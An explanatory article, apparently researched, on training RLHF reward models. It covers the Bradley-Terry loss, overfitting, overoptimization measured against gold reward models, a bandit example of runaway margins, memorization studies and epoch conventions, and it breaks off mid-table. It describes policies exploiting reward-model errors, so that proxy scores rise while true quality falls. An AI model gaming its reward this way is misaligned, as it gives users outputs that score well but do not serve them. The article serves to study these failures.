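# When to stop training a reward model, and what overtraining does to the policy

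## Reward models and the training that uses them

A reward model is a language model adapted to output a single number instead of text. Given a prompt and an answer, it produces a score meant to predict which answers people prefer. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods that turned plain text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. People compare answers, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. A second language model, called the policy, then trains on the reward model's scores, because having people judge every answer would be far too slow and expensive.

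Overtraining means training a reward model past the point at which it is most useful for training the policy. An overtrained model can memorize its comparisons and become overconfident, and the policy may learn its errors. Stopping too early leaves the reward model's scores crude.

### From comparisons to scores

Two OpenAI papers set the pattern for most later work. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) dealt with summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to general instructions and introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Both teams first fine-tuned a pretrained language model on examples written by people, then sampled several answers to each prompt and had paid labelers judge them.

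Each resulting preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a label for the one the labeler preferred. Ouyang and colleagues had their labelers rank between four and nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. The labels are noisy. Those labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so nobody should expect a reward model to match close to 100% of new labels.

The reward model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. A language model normally ends in a layer that converts its internal state into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers replace that layer with a scoring head, a single row of weights that converts the internal state at the end of the answer into one number. These weights start out random, so the initial scores are meaningless.

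Training needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online RLHF textbook, gives the derivation. Suppose each answer has a hidden positive strength $p$, and that a judge picks answer $i$ over answer $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

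Scores can be negative and strengths cannot, so write $p = e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The natural aim is to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Taking logarithms and flipping the sign turns that aim into a loss to minimize, averaged over all pairs:

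$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the answer the labeler chose and $y_r$ the one the labeler rejected. This is the Bradley-Terry loss.

The reward model's training loss depends only on the margin, the difference between the scores of the two answers in a pair. Adding 100 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, and so does adding a different constant for each prompt, because both answers in a pair share a prompt. A raw score of 2.1 therefore has no meaning on its own, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero. Doubling every score, however, pushes every predicted probability toward 0 or 1, although it preserves all the rankings.

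If a reward model gives the preferred answer in a pair 1.3 and the other 0.5, the margin is 0.8. The predicted probability that a labeler prefers the first is $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$, and the loss is $-\log 0.69 \approx 0.37$. If the labeler had picked the other answer, the loss would have been $-\log 0.31 \approx 1.17$. Equal scores give a loss of 0.693, the same as random guessing, which is a useful baseline for reading loss curves. A training step on the example pair widens the margin, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has magnitude $1 - 0.69 = 0.31$. At a margin of 3, the loss is down to 0.049 and the gradient magnitude to 0.047. Neither reaches zero at any finite margin, so the model can always lower its loss on a correctly ranked pair by becoming more certain.

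### Training pairs and held-out pairs

The optimizer processes the pairs in batches and adjusts the weights after each one. One full pass over the training data is an epoch. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) trained reward models on 300,000 pairs in batches of 600, so one epoch came to 500 adjustments. A second epoch would have repeated the same pairs. Lambert notes that most developers stop after one epoch. During training, developers can save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and use any of them as the finished reward model.

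To compare checkpoints, developers keep some pairs out of training. Held-out loss is the Bradley-Terry loss on those pairs, and held-out accuracy is the share of them that the model ranks the way the labeler did. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by user, so that no user with prompts in the training set also had prompts in the validation or test sets. A looser split can put near-copies of training prompts among the held-out pairs, which makes the model look better than it is.

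### Two ways to use the scores

The simplest use leaves the policy's weights alone. In best-of-N sampling, the starting policy $\pi_0$ writes $N$ answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score:

$$y = y_{k^*}, \qquad k^* = \arg\max_{k \le N} r(x, y_k).$$

With $N = 1$, best-of-$N$ is the same as the starting policy. As $N$ grows, the reward model has more influence on which answer is returned, and the returned answers become less typical of the starting policy. The standard measure of that drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)]$ over the new policy's answers. For best-of-$N$, papers usually compute it as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which gives 1.8 for $N = 16$ and 5.9 for $N = 1{,}000$.

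Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula, often quoted as exact, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence can never exceed $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, but the formula grows without limit as $N$ increases. The formula is a good approximation when each answer is improbable enough that repeats are rare among the $N$ samples, as with most long answers. Recent work such as *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) gives the formula as an upper bound.

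The other main use changes the policy itself. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples answers from the current policy, scores them, and makes the tokens of better-than-expected answers more likely, while limiting how far any one update can go. The reward for an answer is not the bare score but

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

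The second term is the KL penalty. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write some answer, and $\beta = 0.1$, that answer loses $0.1 \times \log 10 \approx 0.23$ points. *Safe RLHF* (2023) explains that, in practice, the algorithm applies the penalty at each token and adds the reward model's score only at the last one. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on. Developers differ a lot in how much they rely on it. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic set the coefficient at 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Divergences were typically below 100, which made the penalty less than a tenth of a point, and the researchers suspected that they could have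 dropped it altogether.

If the optimization were perfect, the policy would be $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling them does not change its choice. Overconfidence in a reward model that ranks answers well therefore does no harm in best-of-N sampling, but it can move a PPO policy further from $\pi_0$ than the designers intended.

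### Overfitting is not overoptimization

A reward model overfits when it keeps improving on its training pairs while getting worse on held-out pairs from the same source. Overoptimization happens during the policy training that follows, when the policy's score keeps rising while the true quality of its answers falls. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, explains that overfitting involves the same metric on different data, whereas in overoptimization the metric itself was never quite right. Researchers have not always kept the two terms separate. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, wrote that the optimization "eventually overfits" when describing policies that had been pushed too hard against a reward model.

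A reward model can be free of overfitting and still be overoptimized. For example, a reward model might rank answers perfectly except that it gives the highest scores to answers containing a certain phrase, which appears in one answer in a thousand, always a bad one. Only about one pair in 500 would contain such an answer, so the flaw would lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points on both training and held-out pairs, too little for anyone to notice. Best-of-4 sampling would return a bad answer 0.4% of the time, while best-of-1,000 would return one 63% of the time.

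*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an exact example of the same point, using a handful of possible outputs and a hand-written flawed score, so there is no training data to overfit. When the score overrated rare, poor outputs, optimization first raised true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, then lowered it to 0.40 as optimization pressure increased. When the largest error was on an already common output, true reward fell from the start.

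Over-optimization also occurs when humans judge the results. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and had labelers compare their summaries with human-written reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. One over-optimized policy summarized a post about a broken fridge as "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", and its other summaries followed nearly the same template.

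The two problems overlap. A reward model fitted to a finite sample learns accidental patterns in that sample, and optimization can exploit the resulting errors as readily as any others. To try to isolate these errors, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, trained policies against one and scored them with both. The two scores agreed early in policy training, but later the reward model that was not used for training gave the lower one. The gap reveals errors specific to one half of the data but not errors that both models share, as the researchers acknowledged. A bias in the labelers would cause shared errors.

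### Measuring true quality with a gold reward model

Tracking true quality throughout a training run would take an enormous number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work, and treated its scores as true quality. This gold reward model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers held out 10% of the pairs and used the rest to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-N sampling and by PPO, and scored the answers with the gold model, which the optimization did not use.

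Proxy scores kept climbing. Gold scores rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each method. The first curve peaks at $d = a/2b$. They chose its form after looking at data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $N = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$ for best-of-N, meaning a later peak and a gentler decline, and more training pairs also helped. PPO used up far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so the distance is a poor way of comparing the two methods with each other.

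These curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts are much messier. Gao and colleagues printed the best-of-N answers to a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", as chosen by a 12-million-parameter proxy:

| N | Answer selected | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
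| 10,000 | a definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The sponge is the right answer, but the proxy scored another answer higher once there were more candidates. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge. The gold model is a stand-in for human judgment with flaws of its own, and the method measures only how far a proxy departs from it. The method can't detect differences between the gold model and real people, or between what labelers pick and what they actually want.

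The method is still in use, with bigger models. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained for one epoch on between 600 and 300,000 pairs. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence allowed to the policy. Once $\log M$ is the smaller term, letting the policy move further adds no achievable gain, and more comparisons raise the limit only slowly. Going from 600 pairs to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 40%. The measured peaks fit this form well, but for the smallest proxies a plain $\log M$ fits about equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

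Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty and found that it worked like stopping the policy's training early. The penalty changed how far the policy moved but not its gold score at a given distance, although they warned that this result might depend on their settings. Before deciding when to stop the policy, a developer has to choose a reward model checkpoint. The checkpoints from a single run differ in held-out loss, held-out accuracy and confidence, but none of these numbers directly measures how reliable a checkpoint will remain once a policy starts optimizing against it.

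## How a reward model overfits its comparisons

A single label on a pair amounts to a target probability of 1. The sigmoid reaches 1 only at an infinite margin, as *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out, so the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the margin widens. If ten people judged the pair and seven chose answer A, the loss would instead be lowest at a margin of $\log(7/3) \approx 0.85$, where the predicted probability is 0.7. But preference datasets usually hold only one label per pair.

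### Margins that grow without limit

Suppose that the margin $m$ of one pair is the only thing training can change. Each gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ then gives

$$m_{t+1} = m_t + \eta\,\big(1 - \sigma(m_t)\big).$$

Once $m$ is large, $1 - \sigma(m)$ is close to $e^{-m}$, so the margin grows at a rate of about $\eta e^{-m}$. This gives $m \approx \log(\eta t)$, so growth slows but never stops. Starting from zero with small steps, the margin reaches 2.2 when $\eta t = 10$, 4.6 at 100 and 6.9 at 1,000, and the predicted probability rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%.

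A real reward model has many pairs, and they share weights. Training it is logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, and mathematicians understand logistic regression well when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied the case where some choice of weights gets every training example right. They proved that gradient descent then produces weights of the form

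$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat{w}$ is a fixed vector and the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows far more slowly, if at all. The vector $\hat{w}$ points in the direction that separates the training examples by the widest gap. So the direction of the weights settles down while their length keeps growing.

The direction of a reward model's weight vector determines its rankings, and the vector's length determines its confidence. If the final direction misranks even one held-out pair, the loss on that pair grows with $\log t$, and eventually so does the total held-out loss, even though the rankings may still be improving. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 epochs and found that its validation loss rose from 0.52 at epoch 50 to 1.18 at the end, while its error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

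The theorem covers linear models and plain gradient descent. Adam, the optimizer behind most language model training, can settle on a different direction, as the same researchers showed on a toy dataset. In a network, margins can grow through longer hidden states as well as through the scoring head. But the loss has no minimum, whichever optimizer is used.

As the model grows more confident, its predictions about pairs that nobody compared also change, because margins add up. The margin between answers $i$ and $j$ is the margin between $i$ and $k$ plus the margin between $k$ and $j$. If the model gives $i$ a 99% chance of beating $k$, and $k$ a 2% chance of beating $j$, the implied chance that $i$ beats $j$ is 67%. Raising the 99% to 99.9% raises the 67% to 95%. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) derives this sensitivity for the Bradley-Terry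 model. It is a problem only when some probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and long training pushes them there.

### A bandit with three arms

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a small example in which unlimited margins ruin the policy. The example is a multi-armed bandit, the standard model of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payoffs. There is one prompt, each arm is a possible answer, and the reward model is a table with one adjustable score per arm.

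Arm 1 has a true reward of 1, and arms 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so arm 1 beats either of the others with probability $e/(e+1) \approx 0.73$. The dataset contains a thousand comparisons of arms 1 and 2, and one comparison of arms 1 and 3.

Arm 1 wins about 731 of the thousand comparisons, and the loss on them is lowest at a margin of $\log(731/269) \approx 1.00$, which is correct. The loss on the single comparison between arms 1 and 3 has no minimum at any finite margin. Arm 1 wins that comparison with probability 0.73, and full training then pushes arm 3's score toward minus infinity. The resulting margin is far too large, but arm 1 still ranks first. Arm 3 wins with probability 0.27, and full training then ranks it first by a margin that grows without limit. A policy that maximizes this reward without a KL penalty will always choose arm 3, whose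 true reward is zero.

Zhu and colleagues turned the example into two formal results. Write $\hat r$ for the scores that full training converges to, $r^*$ for the true rewards, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the average loss on fresh comparisons from the same source. Their Theorem 2.2 states that for any number of comparisons $n > 500$ there is a three-armed bandit in which, with probability at least 0.09,

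$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) - \mathcal{L}(r^*) \ge C \quad \text{for every } C, \text{ however large.}$$

The proof lets each comparison involve arm 3 with probability $1/n$. The chance that exactly one of the $n$ comparisons does so is at least 0.36, and the chance that this one goes the wrong way is at least 0.26, which multiplies out to 0.09. (The 0.27 above takes the single comparison as given.) Corollary 2.3 covers the policy. Let $\hat\pi_\infty$ be the policy that always picks the arm with the highest learned score. With probability at least 0.09,

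$$\max_a r^*(a) - r^*(\hat\pi_\infty) \ge 1.$$

No true reward is above 1 or below 0, so this is the worst result possible.

The corollary matters more in practice than the theorem. Arm 3 appears in about one fresh comparison in a thousand, so even a reversed margin of 7 would raise the average loss by less than 0.005. Raising the loss by 1 would take a margin of about 1,400, which no training run could reach because the margin grows only logarithmically. But the ranking is wrong as soon as arm 3's score passes arm 1's. Like the rare phrase in the earlier example, the reversal would hardly show on held-out pairs, but a policy trained against the reward model would exploit it.

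The risk is also higher with more than three arms. If ten arms are each compared once with arm 1, the chance that at least one wins is $1 - 0.73^{10}$, or about 96%. The problem goes away if the comparison frequencies stay fixed and the dataset keeps growing, because every pair then collects enough labels to have a finite optimum. But real preference datasets grow mostly by adding new prompts and answers, so most answers are still rarely compared, like arm 3.

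### After one gradient step

The same paper offers a reason why stopping early works. Let $n_+(a)$ and $n_-(a)$ be the number of comparisons that arm $a$ won and lost. Theorem 3.1 states that if all scores start out equal, one gradient step produces

$$\hat r(a) - \hat r(a') = \alpha\Big(\big[n_+(a) - n_-(a)\big] - \big[n_+(a') - n_-(a')\big]\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. (The proof drops constant factors, which affects the size of the scores but not their order.) Early in training, then, scores depend on net wins. In the unlucky version of the example, arm 1 has about 731 wins and 270 losses, for 461 net wins. Arm 3 has one. Arm 1 leads comfortably, because a single comparison can count for only one.

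How long does the lead last? Carrying the calculation forward, with a learning rate of 1 on the average loss, gives these margins:

| Gradient steps | Arm 1 minus arm 2 (true value 1) | Arm 1 minus arm 3 (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 600 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 6,000 | 1.00 | −2.0 |
| 60,000 | 1.00 | −4.4 |

From roughly step 10 to step 600, the model has learned the well-covered comparison but has not yet fit the lone wrong label. Even in this window, the margin over arm 3 reaches only about half its true value before declining. Early stopping avoids the reversal here, but it can't recover information missing from the data.

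Each step in this calculation uses the whole dataset and so counts as one epoch, which means the window would end after about 600 epochs. With a learning rate ten times smaller, it would end after about 6,000. The bandit therefore supports the claim that a good stopping time exists, but gives no evidence that it is one or two epochs.

Net wins are also a crude way to rank answers. An answer that won 60 of its 100 comparisons has 20 net wins, so it would rank above an answer that won all ten of its comparisons and has only 10. Zhu and colleagues regard this as usefully cautious, since it gives lower ranks to answers with little evidence behind them. It helps if rarely compared answers tend to be worse than their few labels suggest, and hurts if some of them are excellent. They also acknowledge that scores after one step may be far from the truth. Their own method gradually replaces the labels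 with the model's predictions, which is meant to allow longer training.

In a simulation with 60 comparisons and 10 or 20 arms, standard training overfit, and the resulting policies lost true reward as the KL constraint loosened. The simulation used only one random seed because the trade-off between reward and KL divergence depends heavily on which comparisons are sampled.

### What a table of scores leaves out

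In the bandit, arm 3's score rises only because of arm 3's own comparison. A language model uses the same weights for all its answers, so a label on one answer also changes the scores of every answer that the network represents in a similar way.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) draws this contrast in a simplified setting with one-token answers. It compares a reward model that has a scoring head with an implicit reward model, which is a language model whose own output probabilities serve as the score. Both fit the training data perfectly. The implicit model has a separate row of weights for each token, and a token that never appears in training gets zero gradient, so the model learns nothing about unseen answers, just like the bandit's table. The model with a scoring head can rank unseen answers correctly because the head reads hidden states that seen and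 unseen answers share.

Sharing parameters across answers can help or harm. If arm 3 resembled a hundred other mediocre answers that had lost their comparisons, their labels would hold its score down, and one lucky win would matter much less. But if the network fits that win, it may do so through a feature that arm 3 shares with other bad answers, and then all of their scores go up. We can't tell from the bandit example which effect is larger in practice.

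The example also leaves out systematic error. More comparisons would correct its wrong label, which is due to chance, but they would only strengthen the model's preference for longer answers if labelers consistently favored them. Zhu and colleagues attribute overfitting to variance in the preference data but say bias may also contribute.

### Labels that people disagree about

A label that goes against the majority can reflect the annotator's real preference. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes annotators who make no random errors. Each answer has a fixed value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the answer with the higher total. If the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution, the pooled labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The 27% who prefer arm 3 may therefore have different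 tastes from the rest. A single label records only one person's preference, so it can't show how annotators are divided.

Disagreement among people limits how confident a reward model should be. Suppose that every pair in a dataset divides people 73 to 27. A model that always ranks the majority's choice first, with a margin of 1, has a held-out loss of 0.58, which is the lowest possible. At a margin of 3, the model ranks every pair the same way and its accuracy is still 73%, but its loss rises to 0.86, which is worse than the 0.69 from random guessing. If people had all agreed, the larger margin would not have raised the loss.

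Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, worked out what noise of this kind does to a linear model with more parameters than training examples. The labels are random, so no model could predict new ones perfectly. But with so many parameters, some choice of weights always fits the training labels perfectly, the unlucky ones included. Gradient descent heads for such a fit. The researchers proved that:

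- with a well-chosen stopping time, the loss on new data approaches the best possible value as the dataset grows, and the predicted probabilities approach the true ones;
- without stopping, the loss on new data goes to infinity, and the calibration error never falls below a positive constant.

Noise can damage a reward model's rankings as well as its confidence. For one broad class of problems, Wu and colleagues showed that any model that fits all $n$ of its training labels has an excess error rate of at least $1/\sqrt{\log n}$, up to constants. Going from a thousand examples to a million lowers that bound by only about 30%. Gradient descent with early stopping needs far less data to reach a small error.

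This seems to conflict with the image classifier of Soudry and colleagues, whose error rate kept falling for thousands of epochs. The most likely explanation is that preference labels are much noisier than image labels. Fitting every image label does little harm because people seldom disagree about whether a photograph shows a frog or a truck, but they often disagree about which of two answers is better, as the InstructGPT labelers did.

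The proof concerns linear models with Gaussian features, and its stopping time depends on the unknown true weights. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a practical algorithm. As with the bandit, the proof shows that a good stopping time exists but not how to find it.

### What reward models memorize

None of this theory looks at which comparisons a real reward model memorizes. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured it directly. High accuracy on a training pair proves little, since a model that had learned sensible general rules would rank most training pairs correctly anyway. The researchers therefore used counterfactual memorization, which compares models that trained on a pair with models that did not:

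$$\text{memorization} = \mathbb{E}\big[p \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p \mid \text{pair held out}\big],$$

where $p$ is the probability the reward model gives to the labeler's actual choice. A pair that scores 0.95 in training and 0.90 when held out needed almost no memorization. One that scores 0.90 and 0.30 was learned by heart.

To estimate both averages, the team trained 25 reward models per dataset on different subsets, so that each pair was used to train 20 models and held out from the other five. They split the data by user so that a model couldn't infer a person's held-out choices from their other choices.

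One dataset, PRISM, has 57,900 pairs of answers rated from 1 to 100 by about 1,400 people. In the first turn of a conversation, the answers come from a pool of 21 language models. The other dataset, the English part of Community Alignment, has 137,000 pairs from about 770 people in India and the United States, who picked the best of four answers written by the same model.

Each reward model was a version of Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta language model with about a billion parameters, and the team trained only an added 2%. They deliberately overtrained the models, continuing for three epochs although validation results were best after one. Accuracy fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. Training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, when the same pairs were repeated, and this staircase shape is a typical sign of memorization.

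Most pairs needed little memorization, since the models gave the right answer a high probability whether or not they had trained on the pair. To find out how the heavily memorized pairs differed, the researchers described each answer by 84 features, such as length, politeness and refusal, and added what the datasets recorded about users and models. They trained a small network to predict memorization from these features and measured how much each one contributed. The features explained 39% of the variation in memorization on PRISM and 33% on Community Alignment.

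Models memorized comparisons more when people had a strong preference. On PRISM, the larger the gap between a user's two ratings, the more probability the models gave to that user's choice after training on the pair. On held-out pairs, the gap hardly affected that probability, except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation because they think a good reward model would handle obvious cases with general rules and reserve memorization for subtle or controversial ones.

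The reward models also memorized facts about how the datasets were made. On PRISM, the most important feature was which language model had written each answer, with an average contribution nearly twice that of the rating gap. The reward models learned to favor the style of language models that users generally liked, and then had to memorize the cases where a less popular one won. On Community Alignment, where every answer has the same author, they memorized the choices of users with at most a secondary education. The researchers found no difference in those users' English or the topics they raised, but they did differ in when they were recruited, as nearly all had joined in a second wave.

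Length and compliance followed a similar pattern. The models scored an answer higher if it was longer or complied with the request, and they did this too often on unseen pairs. When someone had preferred a brief reply or a refusal, the models ranked the pair correctly mainly if they had trained on it.

The evidence is limited because five held-out models per pair give a noisy estimate, and the feature analysis finds associations, not causes. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter model gave closely matching results, but nobody has tested much larger models. The PRISM models were also trained with an extra loss term that depends on the rating gap, which could account for some of the pattern found for the gap. The Community Alignment models had no such term, and the gap was the strongest predictor there. But that dataset has no ratings, so the researchers estimated the gap from prompts that several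 users had answered.

### Does the bandit describe real reward models?

The bandit example describes reward models well in one respect, because they do fit comparisons that go against most of the others, like arm 3's single win, and they fit them by memorizing. In such a comparison, the preferred response might be a one-word answer, a refusal, or the output of an unpopular model.

The bandit is also a poor model of how reward models generalize. Its table of scores would memorize every training pair equally and give no information about held-out pairs. Real reward models got most held-out pairs right, which means that they rely mostly on features that answers share. Those features also cause errors that the bandit cannot make, such as favoring a bad answer because it is long. The reward model has plenty of data on length, so a shortage of examples does not explain this error.

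The rating gap is harder to interpret. The bandit account implies that memorization does the most damage when the label is unrepresentative, which is least likely when the labeler saw a large difference. Memorizing strong preferences would then mostly inflate margins that already have the right sign. The close and controversial pairs that Verhoeven and colleagues would like reward models to memorize are the ones where a single label is the weakest evidence of what other people prefer. Their case for "misallocation" therefore seems weak to me unless such pairs come with several labels each.

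It is also unclear whether the high-gap pairs, which were easy for the people who rated them, were easy for the models. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that the models memorize cases they already handle well, because widening the margin there is a safe way to reduce the loss. But the gradient is smallest on pairs the model already ranks confidently, and on PRISM the held-out models did little better on high-gap pairs than on others. A simpler explanation may be that strong preferences conflict less with one another, so their gradients add up, while gradients from close calls partly cancel. The study did find middling probabilities, on both training and held-out data, for politically charged questions where users' views differ.

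The team measured memorization only after the third epoch, so their results don't show how much the model had already memorized after the first, when validation accuracy was highest.

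## How many epochs reward models are trained for

Most developers train a reward model for one epoch, and Verhoeven and colleagues' models predicted held-out choices best after one epoch. But the evidence for this convention is limited. Some of the best open reward models of 2024 and 2025 trained for two epochs, and in the most careful comparison so far, the best number of epochs depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights.

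### Where the one-epoch rule comes from

The usual reference is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper. Its 6-billion-parameter reward model was trained for one epoch on ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. With 64 prompts in a batch, the run took only about 520 updates. The learning rate started at $9 \times 10^{-6}$ and fell to a tenth of that.

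The researchers wrote in an appendix that changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but that "multiple epochs quickly overfit the model to the training data" and clearly worsened the validation loss. Much of the support for the one-epoch rule comes from that sentence, which is given without figures.

The sentence is also about loss, which can rise just because the model becomes overconfident, even if its rankings don't get worse. The same researchers' models fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations also overfit after one epoch, as measured by validation loss. The researchers trained them for 16 epochs anyway, because longer training raised both the reward model's scores and people's ratings of the answers, and they picked the final versions by reward model score. A reward model has no second measure that is as quick to compute, since the equivalent test would be to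 train a policy against every checkpoint.

Other papers adopted the one-epoch rule. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) cites six works for it, including InstructGPT, the Anthropic paper by Bai and colleagues, Meta's Llama 2 report, and the paper by Zhu and colleagues, whose bandit example gives no reason to prefer one epoch to two. It also cites four works that got strong results from two or more epochs. *HelpSteer2* is on both lists.

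### Nine answers make 36 pairs

How many times a reward model trains on an answer in one epoch depends on how developers arrange the pairs. When an InstructGPT labeler ranked nine answers to a prompt, each answer appeared in eight of the 36 pairs. The pairs are also far from independent, because in a ranking without ties, the eight comparisons between answers ranked next to each other imply the other 28.

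When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfit in a single epoch, during which an answer could be used in eight separate updates. This probably happened because an answer that has won its first few comparisons is likely to win the next ones, so the model can lower its loss by recognizing the text instead of learning what made it good.

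They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch, so that the model scored each answer once and all of that answer's comparisons were used in a single update. This took less compute, and the model no longer overfit within the first epoch. Validation accuracy and validation loss both improved considerably.

With the grouped dataset, the model didn't see an answer again until the second epoch, and the researchers reported that even a few repeats did damage. In one epoch of the shuffled dataset, an answer could get as many updates as in eight epochs of the grouped one. So when two papers both report "one epoch", their models may have seen each answer very different numbers of times.

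### Recipes that run longer

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied why RLHF makes answers longer. They trained reward models, built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, on datasets of 18,000 to 100,000 pairs until held-out accuracy stopped rising, which usually took one or two epochs. For a separate analysis of what the models learned from each pair, they continued to five epochs and noted that accuracy had still not fallen significantly.

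This need not contradict the InstructGPT finding, since one team reported accuracy and the other loss. Singhal and colleagues' models also seem to have memorized little. Averaged over the second to fifth epochs, the margins on most of their training pairs stayed close to zero, whereas memorization would have pushed them well above it. And on one of the three datasets, human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, held-out accuracy was only 61.5% to begin with, so it had little room to fall.

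It is less clear why they memorized so little. The team appears to have used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights, and this would limit memorization. But Verhoeven and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights, and their models had memorized a lot by the third epoch.

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained two reward models, with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters, for two epochs on about 82,000 pairs they selected from public datasets. The larger model took first place on RewardBench, which was then the standard benchmark for reward models and was later succeeded by RewardBench 2.

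They also used epochs to equalize computation. They compared their selection of 82,000 pairs with the 378,000 pairs it came from and with another group's 700,000 pairs. They trained on the 378,000 pairs for two epochs, which they said would match the number of updates in the other runs. That is roughly true of the run on 700,000 pairs if the model saw each pair once, but not of the run on the selection, where two epochs come to only 164,000 pairs. The 8-billion-parameter model still scored highest with the selection, at 92.5, compared with 91.8 with the 378,000 pairs and 86.9 with the 700,000.

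The team later removed training prompts that overlapped with the benchmark and retrained both models, using a small validation set to decide when to stop. Scores rose by about half a point. The paper attributes the gain to the cleaner data, but the stopping rule may also have contributed if the original runs didn't have one.

Teams with very little data sometimes allow far more epochs. In 2023, one group trained a reward model for long-form question answering on about 15,000 comparisons for up to 30 epochs and kept the checkpoint that ranked a development set most accurately. That checkpoint may have come from much earlier than epoch 30, and it ranked only 57% of pairs correctly.

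The published settings differ in so many ways that the epoch counts are hard to compare:

| Reward model | Parameters | Training data | Starting learning rate | Epochs | Updates per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 6 billion | 33,000 prompts | $9 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1 | about 520 |
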